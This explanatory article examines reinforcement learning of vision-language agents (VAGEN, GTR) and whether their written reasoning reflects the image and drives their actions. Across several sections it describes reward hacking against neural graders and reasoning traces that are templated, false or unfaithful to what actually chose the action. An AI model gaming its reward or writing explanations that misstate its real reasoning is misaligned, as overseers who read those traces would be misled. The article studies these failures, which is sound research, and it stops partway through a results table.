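# Emergent reasoning patterns in vision-language agents trained by reinforcement learning, and how to judge whether the reasoning is genuine

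## Vision-language agents, reinforcement learning and the meaning of genuine reasoning

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. A vision-language agent is a VLM that acts over several turns and receives a new observation after each action. It might steer a robot arm, find its way through a simulated house or solve a puzzle on a screen. Many such agents write out reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

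Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Success rates usually rise, and the written reasoning changes too, sometimes into stock sentences that would fit any picture. This matters to people who read the reasoning to debug an agent or to catch a mistake before a robot makes it. They assume the text explains why the agent acts as it does, and whether that assumption is safe depends on how the text relates to the image the agent sees and the action it then takes.

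### One turn of Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets inside a walled grid. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a small version as one of five training tasks for agents built on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The board is six cells by six, has one box and takes at least five moves to solve. The agent has three turns of up to three moves each.

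At the start of each turn, the agent receives the rules and a picture of the board. In the fullest format that Wang and colleagues tried, it describes what it observes, reasons about what to do, predicts the next state and then gives its moves, with tags around each part. The prompt contains a worked example in which the box is below the player and the target is below the box, so the player should go down and push, and the moves are "Down,Down". If the three cells are adjacent, one Down already puts the box on the target. A program extracts the moves and passes only those to the game, which returns a reward and a new picture.

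Solving the puzzle adds 10 to the reward, and getting a box onto a target adds 1. Each step that leaves the puzzle unsolved subtracts 0.1, and each turn in the required format adds 0.5.

The rules of Sokoban concern cells and what occupies them, but a vision-language agent receives pixels. It has to work out where the player, the box and the target are before it can plan a push, whereas a text-only agent can get the board as symbols, one per cell. Mistakes at this step are basic. For example, Wang and colleagues print a reply in which an off-the-shelf model starts with the claim that no boxes or targets are visible, though every board has a box, and proposes to walk into a wall to see whether it opens.

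In Sokoban the picture shows the whole board, so the difficulty lies in reading it. Another VAGEN task places the agent in simulated rooms with a first-person view, where the object it needs may be behind it. This task is partially observable, meaning that the observation shows only part of the true state, and the agent must remember what it saw earlier or turn round and look. Such a task is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with earlier reinforcement learning for language models, where an episode was one prompt and one response. The paper also divides an agent's output into free text and structured actions. Free text, which includes the reasoning trace, leaves the environment unchanged, while structured actions can change it or fetch new information.

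### How the training works

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including its observations, reasoning, actions and rewards. Training alternates between collecting rollouts from the current model (the "policy") and updating the model based on their rewards.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the agent solved the task or gave the right answer. A format reward depends on whether the output has the required layout, so in the Sokoban scheme, three well-formed turns earn 1.5 in format reward even if the box never moves. The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for a text-only reasoning model, adds the two rewards with equal weight. It avoids neural networks as graders because its developers had seen reward hacking with such graders, where a model earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Some developers also use a process reward, which scores the content of intermediate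 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) instead drops even the format reward, on the ground that it can hinder exploration.

The advantage drives learning. It measures how much better a rollout or a token (a word or piece of a word) did than expected. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, whether they belong to the reasoning or the moves. According to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), the two main methods now in use are PPO and GRPO, which differ mostly in how they estimate the expected result.

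Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the older method. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come, and the advantage, A, is roughly the reward the agent got minus the reward the critic predicted. PPO then limits how much one update can change the policy. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The method maximises the smaller of r·A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where ε is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further in that update gains nothing. On seven robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, this version averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping or any other penalty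 averaged −0.39. The VAGEN runs leave the image tokens out of the update because the agent did not generate them.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic, a network usually about as large as the policy itself. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With an outcome reward, the result is the advantage for every token in that output. Suppose four rollouts start from the same Sokoban board and one succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token of the successful rollout has an advantage of about 1.7 and every token of the others about −0.6. A careless description of the board in the successful rollout therefore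 gets the same advantage as the winning move. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal about the task; *Reasoning Curriculum* filters out such groups. GRPO is particularly difficult to use with agents. Wang and colleagues found in VAGEN that rollouts diverge as the scene changes, so a reliable comparison requires more samples than they could practically collect.

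Both methods often add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. In a common implementation, the penalty for each token is β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two policies. If a token has become twice as probable as it was under the reference policy, the penalty is 0.69β. At the VAGEN setting of β = 0.001, that is 0.0007, compared with a reward of 10 for solving the puzzle. The penalty is optional, and both *AgentMath* (2025), on a tool-using mathematics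 agent, and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit it to encourage exploration. The penalty keeps the agent's wording close to that of the starting model, but does not check the wording against the image.

### Entropy, the usual health check

Entropy measures how varied the model's output is. For a single token it equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each token the model might write next. Two equally likely continuations give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) write in *RAGEN-2* that researchers commonly track reward to see whether outcomes are stable and entropy to see whether reasoning is stable.

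A steep fall in entropy is a familiar warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a large drop to a very low level, with probability concentrated on a few tokens. The more severe the collapse, the worse the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The clipping threshold, the diversity of the training data and the number of updates on rollouts from an older policy all influenced the drop. Entropy can also explode after it collapses, which Verma's practitioner's field guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), lists as a symptom of a failing run. The guide also describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Schulman and colleagues had earlier suggested adding an entropy bonus to the objective to keep the policy exploring.

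Entropy is weak evidence about reasoning, whether it is low or high. Some decline is expected in successful training, since reward concentrates probability on whatever works. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), low entropy means that a model assigns high probability to its own continuations, which does not guarantee that they are right. High entropy can also mislead. In RAGEN-2, the wording of some traces kept varying after they had stopped responding to the input, a failure that shows up in a different measure, mutual information.

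### Four questions in place of one

Asking whether an agent's reasoning is genuine combines several questions, which need different tests and can have different answers for the same trace.

1. Does the trace depend on the image? This dependence is called grounding, and the test is to swap the image and see whether the text changes with it.
2. Is the trace true of the image? In a simulator, a researcher can compare the text with the recorded positions of things.
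3. Does the action depend on the trace? Here the researcher edits the trace, keeps the image and watches the action.
4. Does the trace reflect the computation inside the model that produced the action?

On a board with the box directly below the player and the target directly below the box, an agent might write that there is one box and that it should push the box to the target, then move Down and win. What it wrote is true of every board in the set, so it gives no sign of depending on the image. It also names no direction, so the choice of Down must have come from something other than the text. Another agent might swap left and right whenever it describes a board. Its descriptions would be false, but they would depend closely on the image. If its moves followed from them, it would lose, and its trace would show the error that caused the loss.

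Wang and colleagues print a sample reply with their Sokoban training prompt in which the moves cannot carry out the plan in the reasoning trace. In the trace, the agent places the box on the player's right and the target on the box's left, and concludes that the player has to push the box onto the target. To push the box left, the player must stand on its right, but none of the reply's moves (Up, Down, Left) goes right. The reply would still pass a check for matching words, because the same three directions appear in the trace's prediction of what will happen.

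The question about internal computation is the hardest, and a positive result from editing the trace does not settle it. Suppose the model's internal activity favours Down as soon as it has processed the image. The model then writes a justification for Down and copies the direction from that text into its final move. Editing the written direction would change the move, so the action does depend on the trace, even though the reasons in the text played no part in the choice.

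### Correctness, consistency and faithfulness

Papers on this subject use three terms that are easy to confuse: correctness, consistency and faithfulness. Correctness depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a move solves the puzzle or a sentence fits the picture. Consistency means that the trace's conclusion agrees with the answer or action that follows, which a careful reader can check from the text alone. Faithfulness means that the trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

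A model can give a correct answer that contradicts its own reasoning. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) seeded models' reasoning with a misleading statement about the picture. In one example, the model then chose the correct option while its reasoning trace asserted the opposite. They call this unfaithful reasoning, but they state that by faithfulness they mean only agreement between trace and answer, because the internal role of a written rationale is hard to test at scale, so "consistency" is the safer word for what they measure.

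The stronger sense comes from research on explaining language systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one given to a judge who is weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

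Two of their rules for testing apply directly to vision-language agents. The first is that human opinion of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The second is that human-provided labels for the right answer cannot measure faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a mistake has to contain the mistake. Comparing a trace with the true position of the box therefore tests whether the trace is true, not whether it is faithful. If an agent misreads the board, writes down its misreading and acts on it, its trace is faithful but would fail that comparison.

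A model writes its reasoning trace before acting, so the trace can influence the action, but this order doesn't prove that it does. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that when a model is said to be interpretable by design, this is only a claim until someone verifies it. They point to attention maps, which researchers had taken for explanations until later tests cast doubt on them. They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. It is more useful to establish how faithful the explanations are, on which tasks and for which inputs.

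### Why a success rate cannot decide

Two agents that make the same moves on the same boards have the same success rate, whatever they write. Inferring reasoning from success would require a further premise, something like the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind many existing tests and left its validity open. It looks doubtful for an agent in Sokoban, since quite different computations can produce the same three moves. Failure is no more informative, because an agent can write an accurate description and a sound plan and still make a wrong move.

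In VAGEN, Wang and colleagues trained one agent to output moves without reasoning and another to reason freely before moving. Each solved 57% of the Sokoban test puzzles, but in the first-person navigation task the agent without reasoning scored 0% and the other scored 67%. Letting an agent write before it moves can therefore make a large difference, but we can't tell from the scores what the writing contributed. The agent may have written true descriptions and acted on them, or the extra tokens may have given the model more computation before it had to commit to a move.

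## Why a reward for success leaves the reasoning text unconstrained

An outcome reward gives one number for a whole rollout, which may contain hundreds of tokens. The training method then has to divide the credit or blame among those tokens, a problem called credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same share, whether or not the token helped.

### Eight attempts at one board

Suppose an agent attempts the same Sokoban board eight times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds six times.

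1. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75.
2. Six rewards are 0.25 above the mean and two are 0.75 below it. The average squared distance is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.
3. Each successful rollout has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.58, and each failed one has −0.75/0.433 = −1.73.

Suppose that in one of the six winning rollouts, the agent writes that the box is to the left of the player, although it is below, and moves Down anyway. Each token of the false sentence gets +0.58, the same as the winning move. Suppose also that in one of the failed rollouts, the agent describes the board perfectly and then walks the wrong way. Each token of the accurate description gets −1.73, so training pushes it down three times as hard as it pushed the false sentence up.

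*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that all tokens in a trajectory get the same credit whenever the only reward comes at the end and training does not discount it. This is because the reward still to come is the same at every token, and GRPO subtracts the same group mean from it. If an agent earns rewards along the way, a late turn also gets credit for rewards earned before it, because GRPO compares the total reward with the average from the starting state.

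*TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in models that write code to process an image. Training reinforces the code whenever the final answer is right, even if the code contributed nothing. It also penalises correct early reasoning when a later tool call makes the final answer wrong.

Researchers have proposed many ways to divide the credit more finely. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), methods that reweight individual tokens still distribute a signal derived from the outcome. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) proposes one such method, in which the rollout's overall result still determines the direction of the update. A false sentence in a successful rollout would still be reinforced, though by a different amount. PPO's critic can assign different values to different turns, but it predicts reward, so it doesn't separately measure truth either.

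### When true descriptions win anyway

An outcome reward depends only on the result, so it cannot favour a true reasoning trace over a false one that leads to the same action. Training may still favour true descriptions if they lead to better actions.

The outcome reward constrains the agent's description of the board only to the extent that the agent's success depends on it. In the example, suppose six of the eight rollouts describe the board correctly and five of those succeed, while two describe it wrongly and one of those succeeds. The advantages add up to about +1.2 for the rollouts with true descriptions and about −1.2 for those with false ones. On balance, training favours true descriptions, even though it reinforces one false one. But suppose four rollouts have true descriptions, four have false ones, and three of each succeed. Both sums are then zero, so the reward does not push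 the agent towards accurate descriptions.

Evidence from text-only mathematics is mixed on whether this indirect pressure is enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding right answers encourages correct reasoning on the training problems, though with no guarantee on other problems. It also reports that, before this training, models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of rollouts with correct answers across various models. In a simulation that used accuracy on each problem as a stand-in for the stage of learning, accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed at around 30%. These flawed rollouts helped models improve quickly at first, but rewarding them in full could later keep a model reliant on unreliable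 reasoning.

Reasoning text can be useful and still contain a lot that is not needed to earn the reward. *Think or Not?* (2025) reports an experiment with phone-control data in which a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model trained with GRPO chose actions with an accuracy of 0.74 when it wrote out its thinking and 0.58 when it did not. For the version that wrote out its thinking, GRPO raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.74 while cutting the output from 181 tokens per step to 88.

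### Training thoughts through the actions they produce

*Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later work on thought collapse builds on. The agent uses the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA to write a thought and then an action. A program extracts the action from the text. If it finds none, it picks a legal action at random. PPO then updates the model using the task reward.

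PPO needs the probability of each action, but here the action comes at the end of a much longer text. On a card game called Points24, the log-probability of the thought averaged −37.6, while that of the action, given the thought, was 0.0. In other words, the action was almost certain once the thought was written. In the method's template, the thought ends by naming the action. Zhai and colleagues therefore scale down the thought's contribution:

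log π(turn) = λ · log π(thought) + log π(action | thought)

They usually set λ between 0.2 and 0.5. On a simple task of moving a number towards a target, training failed when λ was 0.1 or less, or 0.7 or more. So the reward trains the thoughts at reduced weight, but nobody checks what they contain.

Average success on four card and number tasks rose from 18.4% to 45.5% when Zhai and colleagues trained the agent with thoughts, but reached only 24.3% when they trained it without them. The benefit varied by task. Blackjack scores were almost identical with and without thoughts, and on Points24, the hardest of the four, the trained agent won 2.3% of games, compared with 2.6% before reinforcement learning.

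### Thought collapse

In *GTR* (Guided Thought Reinforcement), Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method failed on harder tasks. In Points24, the agent sees four playing cards with an unfinished formula below them. Each turn it adds one number or symbol, and it must reach 24 using every card once. Jacks, queens and kings count as 10. The agent loses 1 point for an illegal choice, which leaves the formula unchanged. It gets 10 points for a finished formula that equals 24 and loses 1 point for one that doesn't. Writing (10−7)×(2+6)= takes 12 turns, and the game stops after 20.

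Their other test was ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as putting a keychain in a safe. The agent earns 50 points for completing the task and 1 for a sub-goal, and loses 1 for an impossible action. The simulator normally supplies a text description with each picture. Wei and colleagues removed this description because agents had relied on it and neglected the image.

When training rewarded only actions, the agents' thoughts deteriorated on both tasks, a failure Wei and colleagues call thought collapse. The thoughts quickly lost diversity, became incomplete or incoherent, and were similar in different situations, and the agents then produced invalid actions. At two checkpoints, the agent wrote the same sentence whatever the state of the game, saying that it should append 10 to the formula.

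In one printed game, the agent's text had little to do with the picture. The agent gets stuck at "(10−" and tries 7, 8, 8, 8, 7, 2 and 7, all of which the game rejects. The cards stay the same, but the agent's thoughts list five different hands. All five must be wrong, since each contains a number that the game has just rejected as unavailable. The wording around the numbers hardly changes. In the ALFWorld example, the agent chooses "look" in eight of ten turns, often after writing that the image contains no useful information.

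The agent may have settled on 10 as a stock answer because about three quarters of random four-card hands contain a card worth 10, compared with just over a quarter for any other given number. An agent that cannot read the cards, or has stopped using them, does best by guessing 10 as its first number. Wei and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it is consistent with a reward that depends on whether moves are legal and not on the reasons given for them.

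To test whether the model was too small or the training too short, they trained versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters and doubled the run from 15,000 to 30,000 steps. Both versions collapsed in a similar way, and the extra training did not help.

### A corrector for the thoughts

GTR's remedy is to have a second vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, correct each thought. In Points24, GPT-4o checks whether the thought names the right cards, whether the intended formula works and whether the action leads towards that formula. It can also run a Python function that finds every formula equal to 24 for the cards it sees. If the thought is wrong, GPT-4o writes a better one.

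The agent then learns to imitate the corrected thoughts while PPO trains its actions. Training minimises the sum of the PPO loss and an imitation loss, −Σ log P(token | state, earlier tokens), taken over the tokens of the corrected thought. Minimising the imitation loss is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes a given text more probable. Wei and colleagues keep all past corrections and sample from the whole collection so that the agent doesn't forget what it learned earlier.

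| Agent based on LLaVA 7B | Points24 success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 6% |
| PPO with rewards for actions only | 2.5% | 4% |
| Imitation of corrected thoughts only | 11.0% | not reported |
| GTR: imitation and PPO together | 17.5% | 17% |

Imitation accounts for more than half of the improvement on Points24, but the full GTR method also beat its own corrector, which won 13.5% of games with the Python function. Reinforcement learning therefore added something that the agent could not get by copying the corrector. GTR also ends unwinnable games early and the PPO baseline does not, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of supervising thoughts.

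The correction has to be good and continuous. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight on imitation, the collapse tended to return. Without the Python function, performance did not improve. Replacing the corrections with numerical scores from a model judge raised the agent's returns but not its success rate, an early sign of the trouble with rewarding reasoning content. The group's follow-up, *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that with cheaper correctors, the agent won 6.5% of games using a 72-billion-parameter model and none using a 7-billion-parameter model, which could not provide valid guidance.

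### Three explanations of the collapse

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing supervision, because the reward depends on the action and nothing checks the longer thought. Their corrector prevented the collapse, and the agent relapsed when they removed it, which supports their explanation. But the corrector also reads the cards and works out solutions, so it would help an agent that was simply bad at either. The same kind of reward also did little harm in card games of five steps or fewer, where Wei and colleagues saw no clear collapse, so leaving the thought unsupervised evidently does not always degrade it.

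Weak perception would explain why the agents did so badly from the start, but it cannot easily explain why an agent gets worse during training. Zhai and colleagues attribute most failures in Points24 to misread images or flawed reasoning, and their method reached 22% on ALFWorld when the agent also had text descriptions of the scene, but only 4% with images alone. In GTR-Turbo, Wei and colleagues started from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which won 22% of Points24 games after supervised fine-tuning. After PPO with rewards for actions only, it won 3.5%, and its outputs had become repetitive and templated. This time every method ended unwinnable games early, so a difference in early stopping cannot account for the result.

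*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train an 11-billion-parameter model on a similar card game, with a reward that subtracted 1.5 points for misreading the cards. The model's card recognition improved along with its success rate. On cards of a colour it had not trained on, success rose from 23.6% to 41.2%. This is good evidence that training can improve what a model reads from an image when the reward penalises misreading, but it does not show that a reward for winning alone would have been enough.

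The remaining possible cause is unstable optimisation. In *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025) found that the method of Zhai and colleagues depends heavily on λ. In a simple navigation task, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55% success with λ = 0.35 (with a standard deviation of 38 points between runs) and 82% with λ = 0.5. Their alternative drops λ and applies PPO to each token separately. It trains the critic for a while before the policy, prevents the critic's errors from altering the shared network, and penalises large changes in the policy. With this method, the same model averaged 93%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

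Bredis and colleagues did not supervise the thoughts, and their method still reached high success in five of six environments, so an outcome reward does not always lead to collapse. But the six environments include ALFWorld and an easier two-card game and leave out Points24, and the scores measure success, not the accuracy of the thoughts. A steadier optimiser might also produce agents that succeed while writing nonsense.

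GTR-Turbo comes closest to separating the explanations, but its result fits both missing supervision and unstable optimisation. It replaces GPT-4o as teacher with a merger of the agent's own earlier checkpoints, which has no outside knowledge of cards or formulas. An agent whose thoughts stayed close to this teacher's won 53.5% of Points24 games, compared with 44.5% with GPT-4o as corrector. The agent therefore did not need an outside model with better vision to avoid collapse. Wei and colleagues regard the merged model as a better reasoner, and report that using the starting model as a fixed reference did not give stable improvement. But a merged model also changes slowly, so staying close to it could steady the training.

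The most likely explanation combines the two. Without supervision, the thoughts can drift from the picture, and training on long games with few wins and noisy updates does little to correct them. Perception limits how well the agent can do and how much an accurate description could help it. A direct test would be to train an agent on Points24 with the optimiser of Bredis and colleagues, without a teacher, then compare the cards named in each thought with the cards on the table. This comparison could also reveal a less obvious failure called template collapse, in which the wording stays varied after the reasoning has stopped depending on the input.

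## What the VAGEN agents wrote early and late in training

In the VAGEN study, released in October 2025, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five tasks and printed some of the agents' early and late sentences beside the simulator's record of the true state. The agents became much more successful during training. Their sentences became shorter and more alike, and several of the late ones are false.

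### Five tasks and five ways of writing

The main agents all started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters. Two of the tasks are Sokoban and the first-person search through simulated rooms. The other three are:

- **FrozenLake.** The player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to a goal, drawn as a gift, without falling into a hole. The prompt warns that the ice is slippery, but Wang and colleagues switched the slipping off, so each move goes where the agent sends it.
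- **PrimitiveSkill.** The agent directs a robot arm with commands such as pick(x, y, z). The prompt lists the coordinates of the objects, and the agent has to work out from the image which coordinates belong to which object.
- **SVG Reconstruction.** The agent writes drawing code that should reproduce a picture.

Wang and colleagues varied what the agent had to write before its action, and used a format reward to enforce each version:

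- **NoThink:** nothing except the action.
- **FreeThink:** any reasoning in ordinary language.
- **StateEstimation:** a description of the present state, then reasoning.
- **TransitionModeling:** reasoning, then a prediction of the next state.
- **WorldModeling:** a description, reasoning and a prediction.

Another agent, VAGEN-Full, also uses the WorldModeling format. Its training divides credit more finely between turns and adds a reward from a language model that judges the agent's descriptions and predictions.

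| Agent | Navigation | Sokoban | FrozenLake | PrimitiveSkill | SVG | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| NoThink | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| FreeThink | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| StateEstimation | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| TransitionModeling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
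| WorldModeling | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| VAGEN-Full | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first four columns are success rates, while the SVG column measures how similar the drawing is to the original. The overall score is the plain average of all five, which makes the weak agents look better than they are, since even the untrained model gets 0.54 for its drawings. On the other four tasks, the untrained model averages 0.13, NoThink 0.17 and WorldModeling 0.76.

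### From descriptions to stock sentences

Wang and colleagues compared replies from early and late training in Sokoban, FrozenLake and navigation. They report that the agents became better at placing objects relative to one another, noticing what blocks a direct path and planning several moves ahead. They also report that entropy fell steadily, with or without the judge's reward. Late replies had a fixed sentence structure, and mainly the direction or action words changed. The reasoning seemed fairly normal in navigation, the robot task and often Sokoban, but erratic in FrozenLake.

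The change in style is easy to see in navigation. Early in training, an agent looking for a phone wrote that it was on a table in the middle of the room, beside a trash can. The simulator's record shows a trash can in the same direction as the phone. In another early reply, the agent said that the floor was smooth and that it could move forward without obstacles.

Late in training, agents wrote "I will move forward-right to reach the lamp" and "I will move forward-left to reach the pot." The lamp was to the right and the pot was to the left. Neither sentence describes the room, but both give the object and its direction, which is most of what the agent needs to choose its next move. In the other two late examples, which are slightly longer, one agent correctly wrote that it needed to go forward to reach a round container, and the other wrote that a trash can was to the right when it was straight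 ahead in the simulator.

Wang and colleagues report that the agents got better at noticing obstacles, but none of the four late navigation sentences in the appendix names one. Wang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with other examples. Some evidence from Sokoban also counts against it. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used VAGEN as a baseline for its own method and found that VAGEN's agents often pushed against walls. The share of actions that usefully changed the state peaked at about 0.8.

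### Sokoban: correct about the box, wrong about the target

The Sokoban examples are the most informative, because the game has few objects and their positions are easy to compare with the text.

| Stage | True state | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Early | One column, with the target at the top, the box in the middle and the player at the bottom | "Push the box down and then move to the right." |
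| Early | The box is above the player; the target is up and to the left of both | The player is "above the box", and then the box is "above the player" |
| Late | The box is to the player's left, in the same row; the target is above the box | A move to the left, followed by a push that takes the box left "to the target" |
| Late | The box is to the player's right, in the same row; the target is above the box | A move to the right, followed by a push that takes the box right "to the target" |
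| Late | The box is above the player; the target is up and to the right of the box | "The player is below the box, and the box is below the target." |
| Late | The box is down and to the left of the player; the target is to the left of the box, in the same row | The player is right of the box, which is itself "to the right of the target" |

In the first early example, the player is below the box and could only push it up. In the second, the agent contradicts itself. The late sentences are much tidier, and the last two are true, but the two about pushing the box sideways are false because the target is above the box in both cases.

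Wang and colleagues do not label the printed states as before or after the agent's moves, but this makes no difference to these two sentences. If the state came before the moves, a sideways push would take the box out of the target's column. If it came after, the box had failed to reach the target.

Even in the two false sentences, the agent wrote "left" when the box was on the left and "right" when it was on the right. But it wrote "to the target" both times, although the target was somewhere else. A stock sentence can therefore depend on one part of the picture and ignore another, and a single grade of true or false would not show this.

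Even the true sentences omit details that matter for the next move. In the last example, the player is in a higher row than the box and has to come down into the box's row before pushing it left. The sentence mentions only left and right, so if the agent plays this position correctly, it must get the row from the image or from another part of its reply.

The late sentences have much the same pattern as the worked example in the training prompt, with different directions, so the agents may have converged on this wording partly by imitating the prompt. Training some agents with a differently worded example would show how much of the convergence is imitation.

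### FrozenLake: the same prediction for different boards

In a more extreme case from the FrozenLake examples, the agent late in training wrote the same sentence, "The player will be at the position of the gift", for two different states. The prediction is correct for the first state, where the player and the gift are in the same cell, but wrong for the second, where the gift is up and to the right of the player.

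Unlike the Sokoban sentences, this one has no direction word that could change with the board. It is true only on a turn that wins the game. It states the aim of the game, and the agent could write it without looking at the picture. The prompt's worked example again contains a similar prediction, that the player will reach the target.

The agent's other two late FrozenLake sentences do vary with the board. In one, the agent correctly places the gift towards the bottom right, with one hole to the player's upper right and another to the lower right. In the other, it correctly places the gift on the left but adds a hole on the right, where the simulator lists none.

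In both games, the agents' late descriptions of the current state are mostly true, but their late predictions are mostly wrong. Of the four predictions, only the one about the gift in the player's own cell is correct. The agents may have learned to read the board fairly well and to predict success by default. Eight selected sentences are too few to establish this, but it would be easy to check because the WorldModeling format puts descriptions and predictions in separate tags.

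Early FrozenLake predictions were no better, and they were vaguer. In one, the agent wrote that the player would "either go left or right to avoid the hole", but the state shown beside it has the player in a hole.

### Why the scores do not settle whether the text matters

In a blog post for the Stanford AI Lab, the VAGEN team claims that explicit reasoning helps the model choose better actions by forcing it to think systematically. Two comparisons in the table look like tests of this claim, but their results conflict.

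In Sokoban, NoThink and FreeThink both score 0.57, but this doesn't show that the text does nothing, because the two agents come from separate training runs. The NoThink agent had to learn to choose moves without writing, while the FreeThink agent may have come to depend on its text and would then do badly if someone removed it. The two agents also may not solve the same puzzles. If each solves 57% of the same set, the overlap could be as small as 14% of the puzzles.

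The tie also depends on which FreeThink score one uses. A supplementary table in VAGEN, about the method for dividing credit between turns, gives FreeThink a Sokoban score of 0.43 instead of 0.57, and from that score one would conclude that reasoning had made the agent worse. The other FreeThink baseline in that table is 0.39, lower than FreeThink's score on any of the five tasks in the main results. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. If they used 128 test puzzles, as Liu and colleagues later did, the choice of puzzles would give each Sokoban score a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the 14-point gap would probably reflect differences between training runs or settings.

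In FrozenLake, where the reasoning looks worst, NoThink scores 0.09 and FreeThink 0.68. This is strong evidence that letting an agent write during training helps in this game, but much weaker evidence that the agent uses what the sentences say. Even false sentences may help, because the extra tokens give the model more computation. They may also help exploration, because varied text can lead to varied moves, and training needs some early successes to reinforce.

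NoThink's low scores may also reflect a failure of training. In navigation, the untrained model succeeded 24% of the time, while the trained NoThink agent never did. The comparison is not quite fair because the untrained model was free to reason during its test, but a score of zero after training is still suspicious. Training can apparently fail even when the agent writes before acting. The StateEstimation agent scored zero on all four robot tasks, including one where FreeThink succeeded every time. Describing the scene should not prevent an agent from putting down a cube, so it is more likely that the training run failed or that the required format interfered.

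The printed sentences read like the description and prediction parts of the WorldModeling format, so they probably come from neither the NoThink agent nor the FreeThink agent. This is another problem with comparing them to these scores.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the erratic reasoning in FrozenLake may be linked to lower performance there. VAGEN-Full did have the lowest of its four success rates in FrozenLake, but the plain WorldModeling agent did better there (0.71) than in Sokoban (0.61), where its reasoning supposedly looked more normal. The scores also vary with who ran the experiment. Liu and colleagues report only 0.52 for VAGEN-Full in Sokoban and 0.54 in FrozenLake. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the output more random than the 0.7 that Wang and colleagues used in training, and this may explain part of the drop. *What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and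 colleagues, 2026) reports 0.79 and 0.72, almost the same as the original figures.

Two other comparisons are more helpful, because the agents in them all write and only the content differs.

Wang and colleagues trained WorldModeling agents to write down the state as ordinary sentences, a grid of symbols or a dictionary of coordinates.

| How the agent writes the state | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
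| Ordinary sentences | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Grid of symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Dictionary of coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 |

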